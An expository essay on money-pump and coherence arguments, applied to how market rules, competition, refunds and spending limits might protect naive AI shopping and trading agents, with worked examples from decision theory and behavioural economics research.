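# Market rules and platform safeguards that protect naive AI agents from exploitation

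## Exploitable agents and the pressure to become coherent

An AI agent is a program that acts for a person or firm, for example by comparing prices, placing orders, negotiating, trading assets or paying bills. The person or firm is its principal, and the other party to a deal is its counterparty. Agents make mistakes that cost money, and some counterparties will look for those mistakes and profit from them. Markets built for human customers already have defences against such exploitation, including refund rights, spending limits, marketplace bans and stock exchanges' power to cancel trades. How well these defences work for software matters to shoppers, banks and regulators.

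Protecting naive agents from exploitation also bears on an older argument about advanced AI. According to this argument, an agent with inconsistent preferences will keep losing money to anyone who notices, and the losses will push the agent, or the people who build it, toward consistency. The eventual result would be an agent that pursues a fixed set of goals efficiently in every situation, which many AI safety researchers expect to be hard to control. If market rules absorb the losses, the pressure toward consistency might weaken, or it might shift to someone else.

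### Preferences, utility and four axioms

In decision theory, an agent prefers A to B if it would choose A when it could have either. This definition refers only to behaviour, so it applies to programs as well as people. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability the agent assigns to it.

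Suppose a shopping agent has to buy a birthday present. A plain present from a reliable shop has utility 7. A better one has utility 10 if it arrives on time and 2 if it arrives late, and the agent estimates a 60% chance that it will arrive on time. The better present then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, so the agent buys the plain one. If the chance were 70%, the expected utility would be 7.6 and the agent would buy the better one. An agent is coherent if all its choices maximize expected utility under a single set of utilities and probabilities. It doesn't have to calculate expected utilities internally, as long as it makes the same choices as if it did.

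In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices fit this pattern exactly when its preferences obey four axioms. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Transitivity means that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it also likes A at least as much as C. Independence means that an agent that prefers A to B still does when the same chance of a third outcome is mixed into both. Continuity means, in effect, that no outcome counts as infinitely bad. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C once the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B once the chance of C is high enough.

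### A money pump, worked through

An agent with intransitive preferences might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and pay $1 to swap any item for one it prefers. Suppose it starts with A and $100. A counterparty offers C for A and $1, and the agent accepts because it prefers C to A. The counterparty then offers B for C and $1, and after that A for B and $1. The agent accepts both offers, so it has A again but only $97.

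Each swap was an improvement by the agent's own ranking, but together they cost it $3 and gained it nothing. Philosophers call this a money pump, or a Dutch book when the trades are bets. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, runs the trades in the same order but charges only for the last one, which is enough to leave the agent worse off. Nothing in the agent's preferences stops the cycle from repeating. In the story that opens the book, an academic pays a dean $20 at a time to swap between contracts. After paying $60, the academic has the original contract back, and the dean is already offering the next swap.

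The pump works only if the agent has circular preferences and also considers one trade at a time. Suppose our agent knows that three offers are coming and that the counterparty will leave after any refusal. Reasoning backwards, it sees that if it ever holds B it will pay to return to A, so accepting B means ending with A and $97. It prefers C and $99 to that, so it refuses the second swap and ends up one dollar poorer, with an item it prefers to A. The pump fails even though the agent's preferences are still circular. Philosophers have designed more elaborate sequences meant to exploit agents that do look ahead, and much of the technical debate concerns the assumptions those sequences require.

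Some preferences between gambles can also be exploited. Given a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Given a choice between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, most choose the $5 million gamble. Economists call this pattern the Allais paradox. It violates independence, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin flip that cancels the game half the time. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, turns it into a money pump with a switch that starts at the $1 million option. Before the coin flip, the subject pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million option. If the coin comes up heads, there is no game and the subject has lost the penny. If it comes up tails, the subject faces a certain million against a 90% chance of $5 million, and pays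 another penny to move the switch back, ending up with the original option and two pennies poorer.

### From losses to coherence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its early form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He held that self-improving systems will strive to approximate rational economic behaviour, whatever their original design, unless someone explicitly counteracts the tendency. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained that adversaries gain by finding an agent's irrationalities and taking its money, so other agents in an economy push it toward rationality, much as competing species do in evolution. He argued that these pressures reach only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI would examine its own structure for every possible weakness and remove them all if that did not take too many resources.

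The distinction between outside pressure to become coherent and an agent's own reasons to reform matters for market safeguards. A rule that stops exploitation could remove the outside pressure without changing the agent's own reasons. For an agent that cannot rewrite itself, most of the pressure to reform comes from outside.

Yudkowsky's version relies less on adversaries. His central idea is the dominated strategy, a course of action that leaves the agent worse off in something it values and better off in nothing. In one example, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples, and ends with five apples and one orange. She bought oranges at four apples each and sold them at two and three, and no consistent price for an orange fits those trades. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence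 usually takes too much computation. He therefore claims only that humans will probably be unable to see any remaining inconsistencies in a powerful AI system, so it will look to them like an expected-utility maximiser.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, defends a weaker claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), which responds to Rohin Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home, for example, got the trip she wanted, so she hasn't been exploited. Grace accepts the point but replies that an agent's internal motives can still conflict, even when an outside observer could invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. Her example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 version whose only extra is morning classes, and then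 takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for roughly what it had at $5. If the program's internal workings really do favour both gym access and money, somebody has a reason to fix it.

An agent's incoherence can be removed in three ways: the agent reforms itself, its makers or some selection process reform it, or coherent rivals outcompete it. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an AI Impacts page written mainly by Grace, describes this as a force toward coherence whose strength nobody knows. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years and still fail the Allais test. The page lists four conditions that must hold before the prospect of loss changes an agent: the agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the realistic losses must be large enough to make it a priority, the agent must treat them as a reason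 to become coherent, and it must be able to alter its own preferences. Similar conditions could apply to the agent's creators, but a developer mainly wants the agent to do what the developer wants, and greater coherence may come only as a by-product.

### How much the argument can carry

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem proves that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximise expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links four axioms to expected utility but does not involve losses or exploitation. The standard Dutch book results do concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky names as the real argument behind his demonstrations, assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

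The argument that exploitation pushes agents toward coherence is weakest on completeness, the requirement that an agent either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. An agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. Its preferences then have a gap, because an indifferent agent would prefer the egg with the dollar. A trader can try to exploit the gap by getting the agent to trade the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. Thornley proposes that the agent never accept anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. This policy leads it to refuse the last trade and never requires it to act against a preference, so it can keep its incomplete preferences without being money-pumped.

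One critic replied with a short proof that an agent must have preferences without cycles if no sequence of trades can money-pump it. Thornley accepted the proof but denied that it showed such an agent must maximize expected utility. They disagreed little on the substance. The agent that lost $3 above has a real problem on any view, and avoiding it takes much less than full coherence.

Adam Bales, also a philosopher, questions the other half of the argument, that advanced AI would avoid exploitation in the first place. He doubts that immunity is worth what an agent would have to give up for it. Being exploitable does an agent no harm unless someone knows its preferences, wants to take advantage of them and has the means. If the circular preferences concern a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them. Immunity to money pumps is also narrow protection, because an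 exploiter can use other methods against a coherent agent. Fraudsters feed their victims false information, better-informed investors profit from worse-informed ones, and employers with economic power get workers to accept poor terms, all without any inconsistency in the victim's preferences.

The drawbacks of becoming coherent are easier to overlook. An agent that works on making its preferences consistent has less effort left for other tasks, such as understanding the stock market, that might save it more money. Exact expected-utility reasoning becomes computationally intractable once an agent represents the world in enough detail. A system with circular preferences also has to drop one of them when it designs a coherent successor. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A, which is a waste by the standards of the original system, which prefers C to A.

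Bales points to institutions that survive despite having exploitable preferences. Many company boards decide by majority vote. If Alice ranks X over Y over Z, Bob ranks Y over Z over X, and Carol ranks Z over X over Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, though each member is consistent. A democracy's preferences can cycle in the same way over time as governments change. Companies and democracies both survive tough competition, presumably because this kind of exploitation is rare in practice or because the benefits of voting outweigh it.

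The analogy somewhat understates how easily software can be exploited. Few people can propose a series of paid swaps to a board, and directors who noticed that the swaps led back to where they started would stop approving them. A counterparty may be able to send a shopping agent thousands of offers, at almost no cost, until it finds a combination that works. Bales acknowledges that exploitation might be easier for an adversary with access to an AI system's source code. Even if his critique is right, agents still face pressure to become approximately coherent, especially in situations that they often meet and in which someone is ready to take their money. Market rules can change whether anyone is in a position to do so.

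### Three ways to lose the same money

Bales distinguishes pumping an agent from cheating it. This distinction needs a third case, an agent that is naive about itself, because a bank statement doesn't show which failure caused a loss. An agent can be pumped if its preferences are inconsistent, as in the $3 example. An agent that is naive about itself might accept a free trial that later costs $15 a month, expecting to cancel in time, and then fail to cancel. An agent is cheated when a counterparty deceives it, for instance by advertising genuine headphones and sending counterfeits.

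These cases differ in what would have prevented the loss. The buyer of the headphones would have avoided it with truthful information about the goods, and the subscriber with an accurate forecast of its own conduct. The agent with circular preferences could have had complete information about every item and still lost its $3 by taking the swaps one at a time, although foresight would have limited the damage.

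Coherence removes the inconsistency by definition. It does little against deception, because a coherent agent acts on its beliefs, and a liar can give it false ones. Suspicion helps more. Yudkowsky notes that when a well-informed counterparty chooses which side of a bet to take, the choice is evidence that the other side is a bad one. Coherence helps only partly with self-naivety. An agent that plans with accurate beliefs about its own later choices will not fall for the free trial, but the axioms require beliefs only to be consistent, so a coherent agent may still wrongly expect to cancel.

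### Five kinds of safeguard

Under some conditions, competition among sellers can protect an exploitable agent even without a rule designed to do so. Deliberate safeguards fall into five kinds. The $3 pump is a convenient test for each.

A safeguard can prevent the bad trade or cap the loss. If the principal has to approve any exchange of goods the agent already holds, the first swap waits for a person who may well ask what it is for. A $2 spending limit stops the pump before the last swap, leaving the agent with B and $98, which it ranks below the A and $100 it began with. The limit doesn't recover the loss, but it works without anyone having to find out what went wrong.

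Reversing the trades gives the agent its $3 back if somebody notices in time and has the power to undo a completed payment. A rule that reverses only fraudulent sales would not help, because the counterparty in a money pump doesn't have to lie.

Another option is to shift the $3 loss to a bank, a marketplace or the agent's developer, while the counterparty may keep its gain. Whoever pays then has a reason to care how the agent behaves, but the principal may have less of one, a problem economists call moral hazard. Finally, a marketplace can ban the exploiter. A ban doesn't compensate the first victim unless it comes with a refund, and it protects later ones only as long as the exploiter can't return under another name.

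## A naive saver, a monopolist and a competitive market

Competition can protect buyers from their own mistakes. In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018), the economist David Laibson imagines a shopper who would pay $10 million for an apple because she thinks eating one will save her life. Her mistake costs her nothing, because shops sell apples to everyone at the same price. But if she thinks that only one farm's apples will save her, and the farmer knows it, he can charge her a fortune.

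Economists often use money pumps to dismiss unusual preferences. Laibson describes two versions of the argument. In one, people with such preferences go bankrupt and stop mattering to the economy. In the other, we rarely see anyone lose money this way, so the preferences must be rare. Both versions assume that the agent will meet someone who can exploit it. In Laibson's main example, the outcome depends heavily on whether that exploiter has competitors.

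### Two trades that leave the saver poorer

An agent has three days to live and owns 3 units of goods for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3, or (3, 2, 1) for short. The value it places on a day's consumption is the natural logarithm of the amount, so each extra unit on the same day adds less than the one before. It also gives everything after today half weight. If c1, c2 and c3 stand for consumption on the three days, the agent on day 1 ("self 1") maximises

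ln c1 + ½(ln c2 + ln c3)

and the agent on day 2 ("self 2") maximises

ln c2 + ½ ln c3.

On day 1, the agent cares equally about days 2 and 3, but on day 2 it cares twice as much about day 2 as about day 3. Economists call this present bias. The agent is also naive, because on day 1 it expects to still weigh the two days equally when day 2 comes.

With logarithmic utility, an agent that can trade units one for one across days divides its goods in proportion to its weights. Self 1 therefore wants twice as much on day 1 as on each later day. A monopolist offers it the bundle (2.91, 1.46, 1.46), which follows that pattern. Self 1 values this bundle as much as (3, 2, 1) and accepts, and the monopolist keeps about 0.17 units.

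On day 2 the agent has 1.46 units for each remaining day and now wants twice as much today as tomorrow. The monopolist offers 1.84 units today and 0.92 tomorrow, which the agent now values exactly as much as what it has, and keeps another 0.16 units. Over the three days the agent consumes 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92 units, less on every day than it began with, and loses about 0.33 of its 6 units.

A sophisticated agent, in Laibson's terms, has the same changing preferences but knows it. It foresees that self 2 will turn whatever is left into a two-to-one split, and it judges the first offer accordingly. The cheapest bundle the monopolist could get it to accept is then (3, 2, 1), which it already owns. Foresight protects this agent completely, even though its day 1 and day 2 preferences still conflict.

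### What rival traders change

The naive agent doesn't need foresight if traders have to compete for its business. Laibson compares the two cases:

| | One monopolist | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Initial goods | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After the first trade | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
| After the second trade | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |

The monopolist's first bundle contains 5.83 units. A rival could offer 5.9 units in the same proportions, win the trade and still keep 0.1. Another could then offer 5.95. The bidding stops when the bundle contains all 6 units, which gives the agent (3, 1.5, 1.5). On day 2 the agent changes its mind and swaps half a unit of tomorrow's goods for half a unit of today's, which returns it to (3, 2, 1). No trader has profited from the reversal.

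Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general version. Their consumers can have any beliefs about their own future behaviour, however wrong, and their tastes can change from day to day. The main restriction is that preferences must be time-separable, meaning that the value of one day's consumption doesn't depend on consumption on other days. In a competitive equilibrium, where supply equals demand and no trader can set prices, no such consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces its endowment. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, state two further assumptions, that each day's utility rises with consumption at a diminishing rate and that everyone knows current and future prices, which stay fixed.

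Fixed prices provide much of a naive agent's protection. An agent that trades at market prices receives goods worth exactly what it gives up, so its holdings keep their value however often it changes its mind. A bundle with less of every good would be worth less at those prices, so the agent could end up with one only by throwing something away.

Without time-separability, an agent may have a reason to discard some of its own wealth. In a counterexample by Laibson and Yariv, which Selden and Wei adapt, self 1 cares only about consumption on day 3, and self 2 maximises ln(c1 + αc2 + c3) + c2, where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α is ½, goods trade one for one across days, and the agent has consumed nothing on day 1. If self 2 has one unit, it consumes all of it on day 2. If it has half a unit, it saves all of it for day 3. A self 1 with one unit therefore does best to discard half of it. The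 agent foresees its own behaviour perfectly and nobody gains from its loss, so this exception has little to do with exploitation.

Someone who sees only what a protected naive agent consumes can also mistake it for a consistent one. Selden and Wei show that at fixed prices a present-biased agent with logarithmic utility buys exactly what some agent with unchanging preferences would buy. In Laibson's example, that consistent agent would give the three days weights of 1, ⅔ and ⅓.

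The protection weakens when trading costs money. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, find that transaction costs make Dutch books plausible, but only for agents with inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. If each trade in the example cost 0.05 units, the naive agent would still accept both and end with (2.975, 1.95, 0.975), again less on every day. A sophisticated agent would see that the second trade would undo the first and wouldn't pay for either. The broker who collects the fees doesn't have to know that the customer is naive or try to exploit the customer.

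### Mistakes outside the theorem

The theorem doesn't cover an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Laibson and Yariv's consumers change their tastes over time, but on any one day a utility function ranks all their options, and no utility function can represent a cycle. Competition probably still helps, because if many traders can supply each swap, its price should fall from $1 to the cost of carrying it out. But a cyclic agent has no reason to stop trading, whereas the saver has to stop after two trades because day 3 arrives. At one cent a swap, a thousand rounds of a three-swap cycle cost $30, and software can complete them quickly.

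Sugden (2004) comes closer to covering such agents. He models an economy in which rational arbitrageurs compete to trade with consumers whose preferences may be incoherent. One interpretation of his result is that money pumps have benign effects overall. However, his test is whether the economy gives people opportunities, and an economy can pass that test even if some people choose badly.

Agents can also be wrong about what a good is worth. *Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) studies agents that watch one earlier buyer of a lottery ticket and buy a ticket if that buyer did well. The paper shows that a market can exploit these agents through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. Competitive prices elsewhere in the economy don't correct the agents' belief that the asset is worth having.

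Even when identical firms compete on price, buyers' confusion can keep prices above cost. Laibson models buyers who judge each product with some random error and choose the one that looks best. If the errors are evenly spread within fixed limits, many sellers' products look almost equally good, and going from ten sellers to a million cuts the markup by a factor of 100,000. If the errors follow a bell curve, the most overrated product still stands out from the next, and the same increase cuts the markup by only about two-thirds. Markups also rise in proportion to the size of the errors, so sellers have a reason to keep their products hard to compare.

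### Bad outcomes without an exploiter

An agent can lose from competitive trade even when the theorem holds. Suppose the saver begins with (2.5, 2, 1.5), also 6 units in total. Self 1 trades to its favourite pattern, (3, 1.5, 1.5), and self 2 then trades to (3, 2, 1). No trader has gained anything, and the result isn't a Dutch book, because the agent has more on day 1 than it started with. But every self prefers the original goods. Self 1 dislikes the greater imbalance between the first day and the last, self 2 has the same amount on day 2 and less on day 3, and self 3 has less to consume.

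Foresight doesn't help here, even though a sophisticated self 1 knows that self 2 will split whatever remains two to one. If self 1 consumed only 2.5 units on day 1, self 2 would split the remaining 3.5 into 2.33 and 1.17, which self 1 likes even less than (3, 2, 1). Self 1 would prefer a contract that stopped self 2 from trading. Laibson lists four requirements for such a contract: self 1 must see the need for it, it must allow for unexpected events, no third party may help self 2 escape it, and the risk of locking in a mistake must be small.

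Some economists deny that the market has failed this agent. *How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences* argues that competitive markets give people with such preferences the greatest possible opportunity to get what they want, through voluntary exchanges between their successive selves. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a person, since it's hard to say why one self should overrule another. It is much less persuasive for an AI agent that manages someone else's money, because the principal's wishes are the ones that count, and the principal may never have wanted to trade the original goods.

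Governments and employers sometimes supply the commitment that a market doesn't. In another of Laibson's models, some workers plan their saving rationally, some keep whatever rate their employer sets, and some spend all they can. The government taxes everyone and pays the money back as a pension, and employers choose a sensible default saving rate. Whatever the mix of the three types, average consumption then doesn't drop at retirement, just as it wouldn't if every worker were rational. Laibson calls this pseudo-rationality, because the policies produce the rational-looking result. But unlike in a fully rational workforce, many people retire with no liquid savings, and many others save at exactly the default rate.

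### Hidden fees

The saver could see every price. Gabaix and Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), ask what happens when customers compare firms on one price and overlook another. Laibson, for example, found a $29.99 printer whose owner would spend $2,400 on ink over four years if they printed 500 pages a month.

Suppose a bank account costs $50 a year to provide. Half the customers are naive and will pay $90 in fees they didn't expect, such as charges for letting their balance fall too low. The fees cost the bank nothing to impose. The other customers know about the fees and avoid them by watching their balances, which takes effort worth $20.

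Banks compete on the price of the account because that's the price everyone sees. Fees bring in an average of $45 per customer, so competition drives the account price down to $5. A naive customer pays $95 in all. An informed customer pays $5 and puts in $20 worth of effort, for a total of $25. The bank's average revenue is $50 per customer, which just covers its costs.

Competition has removed the bank's profit here too, but the naive customers don't get the money back. Each naive customer pays $45 more than the account costs to provide, and the bank passes that $45 on to an informed customer as a discount. The informed customer is only $25 better off than with a $50 account without hidden fees, because avoiding the fees uses up the other $20.

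The pattern lasts only if there are enough naive customers. If one customer in ten were naive, the fees would bring in $9 per account and the account would cost $41. An informed customer's total cost would then be $61, so they would prefer an honest bank that charged $50. The two options cost the same when the naive share is 20/90, or about 22%. Gabaix and Laibson find that below that level, banks disclose the fee and cut it to $20, so customers no longer gain by avoiding it. The account then costs $30 and everyone pays $50 in total.

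Laibson reports two sets of auction experiments that suggest buyers neglect secondary charges. If bidders took postage fully into account, they would lower their bids by the amount of the postage and the seller's total revenue wouldn't change. In 80 auctions on eBay, Hossain and Morgan found that revenue including postage averaged $7.54 with free shipping and $10.14 with a $3.99 charge. In 76 later auctions of iPods, Brown, Hossain and Morgan found that an extra dollar of postage raised revenue by $1.13 when buyers saw the charge only at checkout, and still raised it by $0.66 when the charge appeared at the top of the page.

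### Why firms gain nothing by teaching customers

An honest bank wins no new business by exposing its rivals' hidden fees, even if advertising is free. If it advertises that they take $90 in hidden fees while it charges a flat $50, a customer who believes the advertisement now knows how to avoid the fees and can stay with the old bank at a total cost of $25. The old bank loses the $90 in fees but keeps the customer.

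The old bank has no reason to teach its customers either. Each one who learns to avoid the fees pays it $5 for an account that costs $50 to provide. The bank would like to get rid of its informed customers, but it can't tell them from the naive ones when they sign up. Laibson calls the loss from teaching a customer the curse of education, and he applies the idea to other markets too. For example, a firm that persuades people that bottled water is no better than tap water reduces what they will pay for its own bottles.

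Customers can learn about a fee by paying it, but Gabaix and Laibson point out that new customers keep arriving, people forget, and firms invent new fees. Customers can also learn from outsiders such as *Consumer Reports*, an American product-testing magazine that doesn't depend on the fees it warns about. Other advisers have worse incentives. Gabaix and Laibson observe that personal finance magazines tend to recommend active investing, which gives readers a reason to keep buying the magazines.

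Developers of shopping agents could have more or less reason to protect users from hidden fees, depending on who pays them. A developer that earns its money from shoppers can advertise that its agent avoids these fees, and a single update could teach every copy of the agent to do so. If enough customers used it, the share of naive customers would fall below 22% and banks would do better to disclose the fee. Until then, the agent's users would get cheap accounts at the expense of everyone else. A developer that takes commission from banks would have much less reason to make its agent harder to exploit.

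## Human traders and card holders: what losses taught and what protection changed

Bank customers can learn about a hidden fee by paying it, and people with inconsistent preferences might learn from a money pump in the same way. Experimenters have tested this by running money pumps on people. Economists have calculated how much ordinary shoppers could lose to one, and have studied card holders before and after Congress restricted card fees. People correct particular mistakes that cost them money, but there is much less evidence that their preferences become consistent in general, or that protection makes them careless.

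### Money pumps in the laboratory

Many people put a higher price on a long-shot gamble than on a safer one, yet choose the safer one when offered both. Researchers call this a preference reversal, and it leaves people open to a money pump because they will pay more for the gamble they like less. In one recorded interview, a subject priced one gamble at 550 points and another at 401, but preferred the second. The experimenter sold the subject the first gamble for 550 points, swapped it for the second and bought the second back for 401, leaving the subject with neither gamble and 149 fewer points. The subject laughed and agreed that the answers were inconsistent, but when asked whether to change any of them, wanted to think a lot more.

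Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, ran money pumps on subjects who showed preference reversals, and the reversals subsided. Simplifying the task also reduced them, so some of the reversals may have come from confusion about the questions. If so, the pumped subjects were partly learning how the task worked.

*Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003) found that people who learned to choose consistently in a market-like setting also chose more consistently outside it, even when the later choices were hypothetical or involved environmental lotteries. Subjects lowered the values they stated for gambles until those values no longer contradicted their preferences. In the interview above, that would mean cutting the price of the first gamble from 550 points to 401 or less, which would leave the experimenter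 no profit.

The spillover is the best laboratory evidence that exploitation in one setting can make people more consistent in another. But the subjects were still valuing lotteries, so the correction carried over only to a fairly similar task. Lowering an inflated price also removes one inconsistency without making a person's other preferences consistent.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, urge caution about the evidence that such anomalies fade, partly because some of it comes from money-pump experiments. A person who has just lost money to an experimenter has good reason to quote lower prices, whatever the gambles are worth to them. The new prices might come from more consistent preferences or only from wariness of the experimenter. Either would stop the money pump, and a record of the trades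 might not be enough to tell which one did.

People can also become consistent when nobody is exploiting them. In one set of experiments, subjects bid for gambles in repeated auctions in which the winner paid the second-highest bid. Preference reversals appeared in the first round, but after five rounds the bids generally agreed with the subjects' choices. In another experiment, subjects watched a series of gambles played out before they made any decisions, and the reversals disappeared. If people can learn from feedback or from watching, a safeguard that prevents losses doesn't have to prevent learning. It could even help people learn if it shows them the mistake it stopped.

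### Traders who keep what they have

Outside the laboratory, most people with inconsistent preferences never meet anyone running a money pump. They more often lose by missing good trades. In experiments, people randomly given one of two similar goods tend to keep the one they got, a pattern known as the endowment effect. Those who would have preferred the other good are worse off than if they had traded, even though nobody took their money.

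The economist John List looked for the endowment effect among people who trade for profit or as a hobby. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), he offered traders in sports collectibles the chance to exchange one unusual item for another. He found no significant endowment effect among the most experienced traders, who made six or more trades a month. A 2004 follow-up used mugs and chocolate bars with people from a sports-card market. Again, only the most frequent traders, who made eleven or more trades a month, showed less of the effect.

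*A Shock Therapy Against the "Endowment Effect"* (Engelmann and Hollard, 2009) points out two problems with the common use of these results as evidence that markets make people rational. If the traders did learn, they learned slowly, since most had traded at that rate for several years. They may also not have learned at all, because people who never had the endowment effect would trade more often anyway. List's other evidence gives a little support to the idea that traders learn. When he had subjects take part in four trading sessions a week apart, the effect declined but didn't disappear.

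Engelmann and Hollard suspected that people were more unsure about trading itself than about which good they wanted. They might worry about being cheated or offending someone, for example, and someone who avoids trades for this reason never finds out that they are safe. Engelmann and Hollard tested this with 74 students in Martinique. Each student took part in three five-minute trading rounds, first with coffee and rice, then with crisps and cola, and then with a notepad and a pen. In two sessions, students could choose whether to trade. In the other two, students who still held their original type of good at the end of a round had to give it back and got nothing from that round.

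Every student then received either a rewritable DVD or a pack of copy paper and could privately exchange it for the other. If the starting good made no difference, the average trading rate across the two goods would be 50%, whichever was more popular. Students who had traded freely exchanged their good 31.9% of the time. Those who had been under pressure to trade did so 46.3% of the time, and their final choices did not detectably depend on which good they had received.

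Three rounds with a penalty for inaction therefore seemed to have the same effect as years of ordinary trading had on List's dealers, if the dealers did learn from trading. Free trading didn't appear to help even students who traded often. Of the ten who traded at least twice in the free sessions, three exchanged their last good, and so did three of the ten who hadn't traded at all. These groups are tiny, though, and the difference between the free and forced sessions was only marginally significant (p = 0.054).

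The students may also have concluded that the experimenters wanted them to trade. Engelmann and Hollard acknowledge this but reply that subjects in ordinary endowment experiments may conclude the opposite. They cite Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler, who found that the endowment effect depends heavily on procedure. A subject may see the starting good as a gift and not want to offend the experimenter by giving it up, or may take the experimenter's choice of good as a hint about its value. If that accounts for most of the effect, the experienced dealers had less irrationality to unlearn than List's results suggest.

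Even so, the experiment shows a weakness in the idea that losses correct mistakes. People can learn from a trade only if they make it or are made to notice what they missed. An AI agent that turned down every unfamiliar offer would avoid money pumps, but it would also get no evidence that it was turning down good deals. Its developer could check for this by testing it on those offers, as Engelmann and Hollard did with their students.

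### A money pump in the grocery aisle

Researchers can use supermarket records to study how much ordinary people stand to lose from inconsistent choices. Suppose a pack of coffee costs $2 and a pack of tea $1 in March, and a household buys two coffees and one tea for $5. In April the prices are reversed, and the household buys one coffee and two teas, again for $5. In each month, the other month's basket would have cost only $4. The household paid $1 more to get the coffee-heavy basket in March and the tea-heavy one in April, so no fixed set of preferences explains both purchases if more of each good is better.

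An arbitrager who could trade at both months' prices would buy the coffee-heavy basket at April prices for $4 and sell it to the household at March prices for $5. The same trade in reverse, with the tea-heavy basket, would earn another dollar. Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, turn this profit into an index. If the household buys basket x at prices p and basket x′ at prices p′, the pump yields

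p · (x − x′) + p′ · (x′ − x),

and the index is that amount divided by the household's spending on the two baskets. Here it is $2 out of $10, or 20%. The same calculation works for longer cycles, in which the household's purchases imply circular preferences among three or more baskets.

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to 494 households that shopped at four stores in a large Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped food purchases by brand and into 26 four-week periods. At least one inconsistency appeared in 396 of the households. The typical inconsistency was small, with an index of about 6%, or $12.80 of the average $213 monthly food spending. Only a handful of households had a typical index above 10%. Poorer, older and less educated households tended to have larger inconsistencies, so they would have lost a larger share of their spending to a real arbitrager.

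Some of the apparent inconsistency may come from coupons, because the calculation used shelf prices and some shoppers paid less. Echenique and colleagues found that pricing errors the size of typical coupon discounts could account for every inconsistency in the data. Their test was biased toward that conclusion, so they repeated it with smaller errors, and had to shrink them to a fifth of the original size before the test rejected this explanation in even 5% of cases. Changes in taste could also make a sensible household look inconsistent, but comparing seasons of high and low demand for ice cream showed no sign of larger inconsistencies.

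A low index doesn't show that households have learned from the market to shop well, either. When Echenique and colleagues simulated shoppers who divided the same budgets at random, only three or four of the 494 were inconsistent in a typical run. Real households did far worse on this test, although they presumably bought food they liked better. An AI shopping agent's purchases could likewise be almost perfectly consistent even if its principal had no use for them.

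The index measures something of economic interest. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, prove an exact link between the amount an arbitrageur could pump from a consumer and how far the consumer falls short of maximising utility. But the index measures a potential loss. Echenique and colleagues call their arbitrageur "a fictional character" and take no position on whether real ones would drive inconsistent consumers out of the market.

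Nobody collects the $12.80 because the arbitrager would have to buy the March basket at April prices and then sell it at March prices, and April's prices aren't available in March. Even if both sets of prices recurred regularly, someone would have to predict the household's choices, store the food and persuade the household to buy from a stranger when the supermarket is open, all for less than that amount. The supermarket's posted prices protect the household, though nobody designed them to, much as fixed prices protected the naive saver.

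Software would remove some of these obstacles. A seller that can show each shopping agent its own prices doesn't have to wait for April, and it can record how the agent responds. Searching for inconsistencies may also be feasible. With 26 periods there are about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four purchases. But Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013), in a comment on that paper, show that a computer can find the maximum index efficiently, although the average index is impractical to compute for large datasets. The maximum is more relevant to an exploiter, who would be looking for the largest gains.

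### Card fees before and after the CARD Act

Card companies collect money from their customers' mistakes every month, so credit cards are a better test of whether people learn from losses. *Learning in the Credit Card Market* (Agarwal, Driscoll, Gabaix and Laibson, 2008) used monthly card statements to study fees for late payment, cash advances and exceeding the credit limit. Card holders who had just paid a fee were less likely to pay one the next month, and fees fell as accounts got older. But the effect of each fee wore off over the following months, and card holders became more likely to pay another.

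A late payment costs as much six months after the last fee as it did the day after, so card holders who had fully learned this cost would have no reason to relapse. The fee probably works partly by drawing attention to the due date. Card holders then keep paying for the same reminder, when a text message could have much of the same effect for free. What they learn is also quite specific, because remembering a due date doesn't make a person's preferences more consistent.

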